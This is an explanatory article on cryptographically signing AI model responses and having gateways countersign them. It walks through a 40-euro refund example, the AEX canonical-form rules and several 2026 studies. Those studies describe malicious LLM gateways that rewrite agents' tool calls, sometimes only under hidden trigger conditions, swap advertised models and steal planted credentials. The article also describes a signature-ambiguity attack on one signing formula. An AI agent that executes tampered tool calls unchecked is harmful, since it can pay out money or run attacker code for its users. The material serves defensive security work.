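# Signed commitments to AI model responses, countersigned by a gateway

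## What is a signed response, and why would a gateway sign it too?

A signed response is the output of an AI model together with a digital signature from the organisation that ran the model. The signature lets the recipient check that the output is exactly what that organisation sent, even if it passed through other companies' servers. Several designs appeared in 2026, mostly because many applications now connect to a model's provider through a gateway, an intermediary that can read and rewrite everything that passes through it. In some designs, the gateway adds its own signature.

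### The path of a request

The client is the application or agent that sends a request and acts on the reply. The provider runs the model. The gateway, also called a router, relay or proxy, sits between them.

Each large provider has its own interface, account system and bill, and a gateway lets users reach all of them through one address with one key. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, name OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey as common examples. These services translate between interfaces, choose a provider for each request, switch to another if that one fails, and track usage. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write that some users turn to gateways for lower prices or to get around regional restrictions. They looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25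 for which a custom address made sense. Of those, 23 let users supply their own credentials or point the application to a different address.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a gateway handles a request. The client sends the request to the gateway with a key that the gateway issued. The gateway checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. When the reply comes back, the gateway passes it to the client and records how many tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) were used. The client may have no account with the provider.

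The client's connection to the gateway and the gateway's connection to the provider both use TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. TLS keeps outsiders from reading the traffic and exposes any change they make to it, but only between the two ends of one connection. Inside the gateway, the whole exchange exists as plain text. The client's connection proves that it reached the gateway. The documentation of *llm_sign*, an open-source package for signing responses, points out that this doesn't prove the gateway passed on the provider's reply rather than an edited or invented one. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes requests that cross several gateways in a row, each with access to the plain text, while the client configures only the nearest one.

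The gateway can rewrite traffic without breaking any encryption, because the user chose it and gave it access to read the traffic, which also lets it make changes. Encrypting the entire message from client to provider would prevent this, but then the gateway could not see which model the client wants and could not route the request. Luo and colleagues therefore favour a signature over selected parts of the message. The gateway can still read what it needs, and the client can detect a change to anything the signature covers.

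### A refund of 40 euros

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles complaints. A customer writes in about order 1842, and the agent asks a model, through a gateway, what to do. The model has no access to the shop's bank account. It returns a tool call, a structured instruction naming one of the functions that the agent offers and the values to run it with:

`refund(order=1842, amount_eur=40)`

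The agent reads this and the shop's software pays out 40 euros. A dishonest gateway could change the 40 to 400. The altered call would still be well formed and name a real order, and 400 euros may be a plausible refund, so the agent would have no reason to reject it. Afterwards the provider's log would show 40 and the shop's log would show 400, and the gateway's operator could put any amount in its own log.

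*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found that in April no provider enforced a cryptographic check between model and client. Nine of the 428 gateways tested were injecting malicious code into responses.

### Digests and signatures

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, which most of the designs use, returns 32 bytes, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. According to NIST's standard for hash functions, any change to a message will almost certainly change its digest, so the 40-euro call and the 400-euro call, which differ by one character, have different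 digests.

A digest alone does not stop the gateway from changing the response undetected. If the provider attached only a digest to its response, the gateway could change the amount, compute the digest of the new version and attach that instead. The client needs something that the gateway cannot recompute.

A public-key signature meets that need. The provider generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. It computes a signature from the private key and the digest (or, in some algorithms, the message itself). Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can produce a valid one for a different message. This works only if the client has the right public key. NIST gives the example of a forger who generates a valid key pair and claims that it belongs to the President of the United States. The forger's signatures would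 verify, but they wouldn't show that the president had signed anything.

The message authentication code is an older and faster tool. Two parties share a secret key, the sender uses it to compute a tag over the message, and the recipient recomputes the tag with the same key. A matching tag convinces the recipient, who knows it did not write the message itself, but nobody else can tell which of the two made the tag. If the shop went to an arbitrator with a tagged instruction to refund 400 euros, the provider could reply that the shop had made the tag. A gateway between them would also need the key to check the tag, and could then use it to forge the larger refund.

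With a signature, the gateway, the shop and the arbitrator can all check, but only the provider can sign. NIST calls this non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot easily deny the signature later. A field's name doesn't show whether a system uses a true signature or a shared-key code, since the web's standard header for signed messages accepts both. In an example in http.dev's *Signature*, a proxy uses a shared-key code alongside a client that uses a true signature, and only the client's entry would be useful to an arbitrator.

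### Commitments

In cryptography, a commitment is a value that someone publishes to fix a piece of content without necessarily revealing it. It is binding, which means its author cannot later pass off different content as the original, and hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the content to people who have not seen it.

A plain digest is binding because finding a second input with the same digest is infeasible, but it hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. Suppose the shop gives an outside auditor a digest of only the order number and the refund amount, and the auditor knows the order number. There are 100,000 possible amounts up to 1,000 euros, counted in cents. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a second and find the refund that matches. Wang and Tian therefore claim only that the digests in their public records are binding, not that they keep their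 inputs secret.

The usual fix is to hash the content together with a random value that the observer does not know. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposed extension to existing model interfaces, lets the client supply such a value, called a nonce, for the commitment to its request. A nonce can also help a client notice when somebody replays an old signed response as if it were new. Guan strongly recommends nonces but leaves them optional so that existing clients keep working.

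Writers on signed responses tend to call any such digest a commitment, whether or not it hides the text. The refund needs almost nothing beyond binding, since the gateway and the shop see the full text anyway. Hiding matters once someone stores the record or shows it to outsiders.

### The scheme in four steps

With these parts, the full scheme is short.

1. The provider computes a digest of the request it received and another of the response it is about to send. It signs a statement containing both. Including the request ties the refund to the question about order 1842, so that nobody can pass it off as the answer to something else.
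2. The gateway checks the provider's signature and recomputes the digests from the request it forwarded and the response it received. If they do not match, it reports an error.
3. The gateway countersigns. It writes a statement that incorporates the provider's signed one, records what it received and what it forwarded or changed, and signs the result.
4. The client verifies both signatures. It also computes the digests for itself, from the request it sent and the response it now holds, and compares them with the signed ones. Only then does the shop's software pay.

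The provider's signature should show that the provider issued exactly this response to exactly this request. The gateway's signature should show that this gateway received that response and commits to a stated account of what it did next.

If the gateway changes 40 to 400, the shop's digest of the altered call will differ from the one the provider signed, and the gateway cannot make a new provider signature. The gateway could disclose the change in its own statement, but the shop could then see it and refuse the call. It could also remove the provider's signature, which the shop might not notice, so the client has to know beforehand to expect one.

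Neither signature shows whether the refund was a good idea. If the model itself came up with 400 euros, both signatures still verify and the shop overpays. Guan says the design does not try to prove that an output is true.

### What the gateway's signature is for

Countersigning is useful mainly because gateways sometimes change responses for good reasons. If the gateway forwards the response untouched, the provider's signature already protects the shop, and a countersignature does no more to keep the amount at 40 euros. A gateway's signature by itself is also of little use against a dishonest gateway, which would sign the 400-euro version as readily as the real one.

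A gateway may redact personal data, convert a tool call from one provider's format to another's, or collect a response that arrived in pieces and deliver it whole. Any of these changes can mean that the client receives something different from what the provider signed. Guan argues that a client would be unusable in many real systems if it treated every such change as an attack, but would lose track of where its data came from if it accepted them all. If the gateway signs a description of each change, the client can decide which changes to accept. It might accept a statement that the gateway removed a phone number from the text, but reject any statement that the gateway changed a tool call. If a statement turns out to be false, the client has a signed copy of it.

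Countersigning has a precedent on the web. http.dev describes a proxy that rewrites a client's request and then adds a second signature, which also covers the client's original signature. The proxy's signature is valid only for a short time.

Few of the published designs for AI responses contain all four steps. In Guan's, which comes closest, the last signer must verify the signed receipts from the provider and from any intermediary that edited the output, then sign over them. In *llm_sign*, the provider signs and the gateway does not. The same is true in Luo and colleagues' system, though they call the intermediary a "relay" and use "gateway" for the component that signs on the provider's side. In Wang and Tian's design, providers change nothing, and a component inside the gateway instead signs a record of the route, the charge and the complete response.

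A client can rely on that record only if it has reason to trust the component that signed it. Wang and Tian provide that reason with a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a running program so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. The hardware also signs a statement containing a hash of the program it loaded, so a remote client can check what code is running before sending anything. Xie and colleagues use the same hardware for a gateway that forwards traffic unchanged, and they caution that such a statement identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless.

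### The precedent in email

Email had a similar problem long before AI models did, because messages also pass through relays that belong to other people. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) sets out the standard remedy, DKIM. The sender's mail system hashes some or all of the message, signs the result and puts the signature in a header. The recipient's system fetches the public key from the sender's domain, through the directory that translates domain names into network addresses. Most relays don't change the content, so the signature usually remains valid. One message can carry signatures from several organisations.

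Designers of signed AI responses often cite DKIM. Luo and colleagues borrow its idea of signing selected parts of a message at the origin and checking them at the destination. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual proposal in the format of an internet standard, models the provider's signature directly on DKIM. But gateways routinely reorder and re-space the structured data in a tool call, and Luo and colleagues found that DKIM's rules for tolerating harmless reformatting do not cover these changes.

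Email recipients can also be lenient. DKIM does not require them to reject a message that fails the check, and a person may still read it and judge for themselves. An agent about to pay out 400 euros has to treat the same failure as a reason to stop.

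## What can go wrong when responses are not signed?

A gateway can harm its users in two ways. It can alter or invent a response, which the client could detect if the provider signed its responses. It can also copy the prompts, files and passwords that pass through it, which a signature check can't detect because copying doesn't change the response. Researchers have found gateways doing both.

### Gateways that rewrite tool calls

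Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 gateways from Shopify-hosted shops and sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a close reading of their full paper, describes the tests. The researchers opened an account on each gateway and used it to run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could do no damage. The agent's tasks required it to run commands, install software and edit files. The sandbox executed every returned tool call and monitored for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. The researchers counted a gateway as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or software package with one an attacker controlled.

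They also sent canary credentials through the gateways. These are real access keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use shows that somebody read the traffic and tried the key. Most were for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and one was for an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50.

| What happened | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) | Could a provider's signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
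| Malicious code in a tool call | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Malicious code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Use of a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 | No |
| Theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 | No |

The two gateways in the second row are also among the eight in the first. One attacked only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking its user, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. A buyer who tried either gateway with a dozen requests would have found nothing wrong. Other gateways may attack only under conditions that the tests never met, so nine is a minimum. A client that checks a signature on every response doesn't need to know what triggers an attack.

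Nine gateways out of 428 is about 2%, but that is not an estimate of the rate among the gateways most companies use. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free gateways ran one of two open-source templates. The researchers left out enterprise and invite-only services and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. The paid sample is too small to show whether paying makes users safer.

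### What a client can do alone

Liu and colleagues also used data they had generated to test three defences that a client can set up without the provider's help. The strongest was a policy gate, which blocks any command that downloads from an unlisted site or installs an unlisted package. It stopped all 1,000 attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But in a separate test, attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time, for example by hosting their code on an approved site.

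Another defence scored each tool call for suspicious features. It caught 89% of plain injections but only half of those that swapped one software package for another, and it raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless calls. Tuned to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 43.5% of the plain injections and almost none of the package swaps. The last defence was a log of requests and responses, which doesn't prevent attacks but helps to work out afterwards what a bad gateway touched.

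All three have to work from the response that arrived, because the client has no original to compare it with. In the refund example, even if the shop refused any refund above 500 euros, the altered call for 400 would still go through. Liu and colleagues conclude that a client currently has no way to prove that a gateway passed on the provider's response unchanged, and they ask providers to sign their responses.

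Luo and colleagues tested four existing defences built into agents and got a similar result. Without them, tampering succeeded in 74.6% of cases. The most effective of the four cut that to 45.6%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 87.2% to 48.3%.

### From an altered response to real damage

An altered tool call does no harm until the agent runs it. Liu and colleagues built a malicious gateway and connected four agent programs to it, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four checked whether a response was authentic, and nearly every altered call was in a form the agent would accept. The researchers point out that a permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped these calls.

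*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) examines whether tampering changes what coding agents execute on realistic tasks. According to *Router-Side Injection* (2026), the study covered four coding agents and four levels of injection, and the baseline rate of successful defence was zero.

Luo and colleagues asked five models to fix real bugs in Django, a popular framework for building websites. They ran each fix through the project's public tests, which check that the code works, and a hidden check for a security hole. When the gateway tampered with the response, 69.0% of the fixes failed the security check, compared with 10.5% in honest runs. Meanwhile, 51.7% passed the public tests, not far below the roughly 60% that passed without tampering. These two rates imply only that at least a fifth of the fixes from tampered runs passed the tests but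 failed the security check. That combination is dangerous because a developer who sees the tests pass will probably accept the fix. The Django sample was small, with 60 instances from 12 bugs.

The team repeated the experiment on 100 programming problems per model from a collection called APPS. This time they also checked whether solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness that the gateway had added. Of the tampered solutions that passed, 99.7% contained it, and none of the untampered solutions did. The overall pass rate fell only slightly, from 65.4% to 62.4%.

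The effect extends beyond code. On Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks for agents in ten different roles, tampering redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Luo and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison. Prompt injection has to overcome the model's training to refuse, whereas the gateway changes the response after the model has finished.

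The researchers carried out all of these attacks themselves, so the percentages measure how much damage a gateway could do if it tried. Only Liu and colleagues have counted the gateways that do try, and they found nine.

### Gateways that swap the model

A gateway can also send the request to a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for this in services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go. They started with the code published alongside papers at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a commercial model, 21 used at least one such service. They then traced the services' addresses through other public code and found 17 services and 187 papers that used them, including 116 papers from peer-reviewed venues. The operators of 15 of the 17 services did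 not identify themselves.

The researchers then tested three of the services, with eight models on each. To identify a model, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For instance, two services advertised GPT-5 but returned answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial on models whose identities the researchers knew, the method was correct 96% of the time.

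Not all of the mismatches look like fraud. In four of the 11, the match was with a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, which is unlikely to save the operator money. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof. They make no claim about what the operators intended and do not extend the results to the other 14 services.

The largest gap in quality was on a test of medical questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. This gap is harder to explain because the fingerprint identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. The resellers may have changed the question or the settings before passing the request to Google. Google's signature on the answer would then still verify, and only the digest of the request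 would reveal the change, which is a good reason for the provider to sign both the answer and the digest.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, whose names they withheld. They trained software to recognise 24 models from the content and style of their answers. It recognised GPT-5 in 97.09% of answers that came straight from OpenAI. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five had recognition rates of at least 89%, including one that matched OpenAI's rate. Three had rates below 50%, and the lowest was 13.09%.

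The same team held 25-turn conversations in which they told the model its profession and favourite toy, changed the toy halfway through, and asked about both at the end. When accessed directly from OpenAI, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly in all five attempts. Through one gateway, it gave the correct profession in one of five attempts and the correct toy in two. The gateway may have switched models, or it may have shortened the history it forwarded to save money, since a client normally resends the whole conversation with each message. A signed digest of the request would expose such a cut, because the provider would have received less than the client sent.

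Two of the ten gateways also overcharged for GPT-4o, by 7.6% and 62.8% of their own published prices. A provider's signature can't prevent that, because the gateway issues the bills.

If a gateway passes off another company's model as GPT-5, requiring OpenAI's signature would expose the substitution. A signature would not reveal a swap made inside the provider, because the provider would sign the substitute's answer itself.

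### Honest gateways under someone else's control

An honest operator can lose control of a gateway. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured gateways as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. Strangers made more than 40,000 attempts to get in, and other people's gateways began sending real traffic through the decoys, about two billion tokens in all. This traffic included 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions, in 401 of which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The users could not tell that their requests were passing through a decoy.

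On 24 March, somebody published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies run on their own computers. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, these versions stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, and people were downloading the package more than 95 million times a month. VentureBeat traces the attack to credentials stolen earlier from Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws.

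*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* recounts that nine flaws in LiteLLM became public on 21 June. One was that the part of the gateway that connects agents to outside tools did not authenticate users properly. A more serious flaw became public in August. It let anyone with an account on a company's gateway make the gateway send the company's provider keys to an address of their choice. Fixes had been available for about two weeks by then.

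*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes the next break-in from the company's side. On 27 May an employee accidentally published a file containing an administrator's key for one of LiteLLM's internal systems. Colleagues noticed and deleted the file about three hours later, but it stayed visible in the project's public history, and nobody cancelled the key. An attacker used the key on 10 October and found a second one, which gave full control over the company's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The attacker then stole more credentials, looking mainly for keys to model providers.

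On 21 October the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker had stolen access to two engineers' accounts and used them to give both approvals. LiteLLM froze the Python package after about an hour and 45 minutes and removed the last of the other copies an hour later.

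An attacker who takes over a gateway still cannot forge the provider's signature, but might well be able to use the gateway's own key. A countersignature would then show only that the message came from that gateway's system. Neither signature would have protected the keys and passwords that thieves took from LiteLLM and its users.

### Leaks that signatures would not have stopped

Dragos, a security company, wanted to know who reads the prompts people send to AI services. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that its researchers put canary credentials into two million prompts and found break-ins at three providers. Each prompt had its own fake credentials and web address, so the researchers could tell which prompt someone had read. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the test ran from July to November and that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. He adds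 that none of the three providers knew about the thieves until Dragos contacted them.

*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a summary in Chinese, reports more of the findings. At one provider, thieves took every request that Dragos sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen prompts included some marked for zero data retention, a setting that tells a provider not to keep prompts or responses after answering. Dragos also found marketplaces that send each request to the cheapest seller, where sellers could read and keep the prompts by turning on logging. Some of these sellers, who seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, tried to log in to the researchers' test servers.

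OpenRouter connects its customers to many of these providers. On 22 November 2026, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* that it had removed three providers and stopped listing 125 endpoints, each one provider's version of one model, as suitable for zero data retention. Some of those removals were only precautions. The company said the findings showed no break-in at OpenRouter itself, that it had told all customers who might be affected, and that it would start running similar tests. By 1 December it had not named the three providers.

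Two days after OpenRouter's announcement, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, admitted that its security software had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for zero data retention, and had visited some of those addresses. The company said it had switched the software off on the affected routes and had found no other disclosure of prompts or responses.

Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, calls the zero-retention setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and blames providers for breaking their promises. This criticism fits MiniMax fairly well but fits the three break-ins less well, because a thief can copy a prompt that the provider intends to delete.

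Every response in these cases could have carried a valid signature. Liu and colleagues make the same point about the stolen keys in their study, since a gateway reads a secret in the request before the provider has a response to sign. Encrypting prompts all the way to the provider might have kept the resellers from reading them, but not thieves inside the provider, which has to read a prompt to answer it. Dragos advises developers to plant canary credentials in their prompts and treat any use of one as a security incident, but this reveals a theft only after someone has read the prompt.

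## How does a provider commit to a complete response?

A signature is useful only if the provider and the client compute the same digest when nobody has tampered with the response. Each works from its own copy, and a gateway between them may have changed the spacing or field order without changing the meaning. A design therefore needs exact rules for turning requests and responses into bytes. AEX, which Guan published in March 2026, has detailed rules, which are simplest for a response sent in one piece.

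### The request and the reply

Most model interfaces exchange JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. The shop's request has one field each for the model it wants, the conversation so far and the tools the model may call. To ask for a signed response under AEX, the shop adds a field called `attestation` and sets it to `true`. Instead of `true`, the field can hold a nonce, a description of which parts of the request to cover, and a flag that makes the service return an error if it cannot sign.

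In simplified form, the reply about order 1842 might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "reply-7",
  "choices": [{
    "message": {
      "content": "The mug arrived broken, so I am refunding it.",
      "tool_calls": [{"function": {
        "name": "refund",
        "arguments": "{\"order\":1842,\"amount_eur\":40}"
      }}]
    },
    "finish_reason": "tool_calls"
  }]
}
```

The `content` field holds text for a person to read, and `tool_calls` holds the instruction that the agent will run. The `finish_reason` field shows the agent why the model stopped, in this case because there is a tool to run. The backslashes appear because OpenAI's widely copied format represents the arguments as JSON inside a string.

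The provider puts its commitments and its signature in an `attestation` field of the response and leaves the other fields unchanged. Software that doesn't support AEX can ignore that field.

### Canonical form

`{"order":1842,"amount_eur":40}` and `{"amount_eur": 40.0, "order": 1842}` describe the same refund but have different digests because their characters differ. To prevent this mismatch, AEX uses the rules that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman set out in *RFC 8785*. Both sides convert the data to a canonical form before hashing it. They remove the spaces between elements, sort the fields by name at every level and write each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. They keep the order of lists, which can matter if a response contains two tool calls. The message can be sent in any layout, because the canonical form is needed only for hashing.

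The rules must exclude some data that ordinary JSON software accepts. A gateway could send the `arguments` field twice, first with 400 euros and then with 40. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. If the shop's signature checker kept 40 and its payment software kept 400, the check would pass and the shop would overpay. Rundgren and colleagues therefore forbid repeated names and require the recipient to stop if it finds any. The shop can also avoid the problem by using the data it has already checked instead of reading the message again.

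The canonical form can also make two different long numbers identical. It treats every number as JavaScript does, and JavaScript cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. For example, order 9007199254740993 could end up with the same canonical form as order 9007199254740992. Rundgren and colleagues advise designers to put such numbers in strings.

The provider's and client's software must also apply the rules in exactly the same way. Guan has not published test data that developers could use to check that programs written in different languages agree, and lists this as remaining work.

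### The two commitments

AEX defines the commitments for a complete response as follows:

```
request commitment =
    SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ sep ‖ JCS(BoundRequestInput(R, B, N)))

output commitment =
    SHA-256("AEX-RESP-V1" ‖ sep ‖ JCS(O))
```

The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, `sep` is a fixed separator, and JCS converts data to canonical form. R is the request without its `attestation` field, B is the client's choice of what to cover, and N is the nonce, if the client supplied one. BoundRequestInput combines the covered parts of the request with B and N in one JSON object. O is the response without its `attestation` field, because the signature in that field does not exist yet when the provider computes the digest.

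The quoted labels are purpose tags. They give the same data different digests as a request and as a response, so nobody can pass off one kind of commitment as the other. The version number in each tag likewise separates this version of the rules from later ones. If the provider returns an error as a JSON object, it can sign the error the same way.

The nonce guards against replays. Without one, two identical questions about order 1842 would have the same request commitment, so a gateway could answer the second with a stored copy of the first signed response and charge the shop again. With a fresh nonce in every request, the stored response fails because its request commitment contains the old nonce.

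### Choosing what to cover in the request

A commitment to the entire request would fail whenever a gateway made a change the client expected, such as replacing its own name for a model with the provider's name. AEX therefore lets the client choose what the commitment covers. This choice is part of the hashed data, so a gateway can't secretly narrow it.

In `top_level_include` mode, the client lists the top-level fields it wants covered. It can also list fields it did not send. For example, the shop might not use `tool_choice`, an optional setting that can force the model to call a particular tool. A gateway could add it to force a refund when the model would otherwise have asked the customer for a photograph.

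The shop should list `tool_choice` even though it didn't send that field. Otherwise the provider would leave the field out of its digest too, and the addition would go unnoticed. When the shop computes its commitment, AEX records `tool_choice` in a list called `absent_fields`. The provider received the field, so it hashes the field's value instead. The two commitments differ, and the shop discovers the change. The list also distinguishes a missing field from an empty one.

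The weakness of this mode is that the client has to anticipate every field that needs protection. A gateway can still change any field not on the list, including a setting the provider introduced after the shop's software was written.

Providers change requests too, for instance by filling in default settings. AEX has an optional second commitment to the request as the provider used it. The provider must compute it with the same nonce and the same choice of fields as the first, so that the two commitments can be compared.

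### One signature for both

The output commitment for a complete response does not depend on the request. The provider links the two by signing a single statement that contains both. If it signed them separately, a gateway could pair the shop's question with the answer to a different complaint.

An identifier for the exchange could not replace the request commitment. In Flores's design, the client generates a random identifier and the provider copies it into the signed statement, which prevents replays much as a nonce does. But a gateway could keep the identifier and change the question. It might tell the model that an entire dinner service had arrived in pieces. The model could reasonably approve a refund of 400 euros, and the provider would sign that answer along with the shop's identifier. Flores therefore adds a digest of the request as the provider received it, which would not match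 the shop's digest of the request it sent.

Flores requires the client to report such a mismatch but does not treat it as a reason to refuse the response, because gateways often add instructions or documents to a request for ordinary reasons. That may be fine for a chatbot, but an agent that pays out money should not act on the response until somebody has explained the mismatch.

### What the client checks

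Under AEX, the client goes through these steps when a complete response arrives:

1. It computes the request commitment from the request it sent, its choice of fields and its nonce.
2. It removes the `attestation` field from the response.
3. It computes the output commitment from what remains, and checks that the provider signed it as a complete response and not as a stream.
4. It verifies the signature with the signer's public key, and checks that this is a signer it trusts.
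5. It verifies any signed descriptions of changes that a gateway made to the request or the response.
6. It compares the commitments it computed with the signed ones.

The client may do some of this work in a different order, but it accepts the response only if every check succeeds.

A valid signature in step 4 does not show that the response is intact. A gateway can change the refund and leave the `attestation` field as it was, and the signature will still verify because the signed statement hasn't changed. Only the comparison in step 6 detects the change, so software that stopped after checking the signature would pay 400 euros.

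AEX also has separately named results for a request that doesn't match, a key that the client couldn't obtain, and a response that someone altered. The shop's software can therefore try again later if it couldn't fetch a key, and alert a person if the amount has changed.

Guan built a working version with a simulated provider in place of a real model. All 60 automated tests passed, including some that checked whether the software detected altered responses and mismatched requests. The tests show that the rules work together in one program, but not how often real gateways would break the match by accident.

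### The refund, worked through

Call the request commitment Q, and call the output commitment to the original response D40. The provider signs a statement containing Q and D40.

If the gateway forwards the response unchanged, the shop computes Q and D40 itself, finds that both match the signed statement, and pays 40 euros.

If the gateway changes the amount to 400, the shop computes the output commitment D400, which does not match the signed D40, and refuses to pay.

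Now suppose the gateway adds line breaks between fields and moves `finish_reason` ahead of `message`. The canonical form removes both differences, so the shop again computes D40 and pays.

If the gateway adds a space after the comma in the arguments, the shop refuses the refund, even though it is still the correct 40 euros. The arguments are a string, and the canonical form doesn't change the inside of a string, so the shop gets a digest that matches neither D40 nor D400. To avoid this, the gateway would have to leave the string unchanged or sign a description of its change.

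### Why fields need clear boundaries

To sign several values together, a provider has to join them into one sequence of bytes. If the sequence doesn't show where each value ends, two different exchanges can produce the same bytes and so share a valid signature. AEX avoids this by putting the values in JSON, where quotation marks and brackets separate them. Flores puts each field on its own line, forbids line breaks within fields and states the length of the response.

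Eigen Labs' *EigenAI Overview* describes a service, available on request, that runs open models and gives exactly the same output whenever it receives the same request. According to Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature*, the service signs every response, and the signed message consists of four values with nothing between them:

`chain_id + model_id + prompt + output`

The first value is a number that identifies a blockchain network, and the second is the name of the model. The prompt is the text of all the messages in the request, again with nothing between them, and the output is the text of the response. With this formula, the following two exchanges have the same signed message:

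| | First exchange | Second exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 1 |
| Model | gpt-oss-120b-f16 | gpt-oss-120b-f16 |
| Prompt | Refund in euros for order 1842 | Refund in euros for order 184 |
| Output | 40 | 240 |
| Signed message | 1gpt-oss-120b-f16Refund in euros for order 184240 | 1gpt-oss-120b-f16Refund in euros for order 184240 |

An arbitrator who saw only the signed message could not tell whether the model had approved 40 euros for order 1842 or 240 euros for order 184.

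A gateway could use the same ambiguity against the client. Suppose the shop's prompt ends with "Refund in euros:" and the gateway adds "400" before forwarding it. The gateway then puts "400" in front of whatever the model replies, so if the model replied " euros", the shop would receive "400 euros". When the shop joined its own prompt to that output, it would get exactly the message that the service had signed. This attack follows from the documented formula and conflicts with Eigen Labs' statement that a successful check proves the prompt and the output authentic.

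The formula also leaves out who wrote each message. A gateway could merge a customer's complaint with the shop's instructions to the model without changing what is signed. The formula omits tool calls too, because the format that EigenAI follows puts them in a separate field from the text. The signature would therefore not cover the arguments of a refund call.

Some third parties rely on these signatures. Recall's *Eigen A I* describes how an agent in a competition can earn a badge by submitting the prompt, the model's name, the output and the signature. The agent decides how to divide the text between prompt and output, and no one can tell from the signature alone whether it did so honestly. Eigen Labs could remove the ambiguity by stating the length of each value before the value itself.

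### How much of the response to sign

The provider could sign the exact bytes of the response, the whole response in canonical form, or only the parts that an agent acts on. Flores chose the exact bytes, which the provider signs after removing any compression. The client must not change even a line ending before checking the signature. This avoids disagreement about canonical form, but the check fails if a gateway moves a single space. AEX uses canonical form, so the check still passes if a gateway reorders fields or changes spacing. But the signature covers every field, so the check fails if a gateway gives the response a new ID.

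Luo and colleagues sign only the execution contract, meaning the tool calls, their arguments and the finish reason. The contract has to include the complete list of calls, because a gateway could add one to a response in which the model had refused to act. It has to include the finish reason because a gateway could change it to make the agent carry on working. In their system, sign-c, the provider signs this value:

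`b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩`

Here q is the request, c is the execution contract, κ converts each to canonical form, and H computes a digest. The values s and t are metadata. As in AEX, one signature ties the request to the response.

The choice determines which changes a client would tolerate in the refund example:

| Change by the gateway | Exact bytes | Whole response in canonical form | Execution contract |
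|---|---|---|---|
| 40 becomes 400 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Fields in a new order | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Extra space inside the arguments string | Refused | Refused | Accepted if κ parses the string |
| New response ID | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Different wording in the text | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

Luo and colleagues compared the options using 439 pairs of honest and tampered responses to the APPS programming problems. They varied how much of each response the signature covered, then counted the attacks it caught and the honest responses it rejected after harmless reformatting. A signature that left out the tool call caught no attacks. One that also covered the text rejected every response whose text had been reformatted, and a signature over the exact bytes failed if a single field moved. Only the execution contract caught every attack without rejecting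 an honest response.

The test favours the execution contract in one respect, because every attack changed what the agent would do, so signing the text as well would not have caught any more of them. The case against signing the text also depends on how often gateways reformat it, since signing it causes false rejections only when a gateway changes it.

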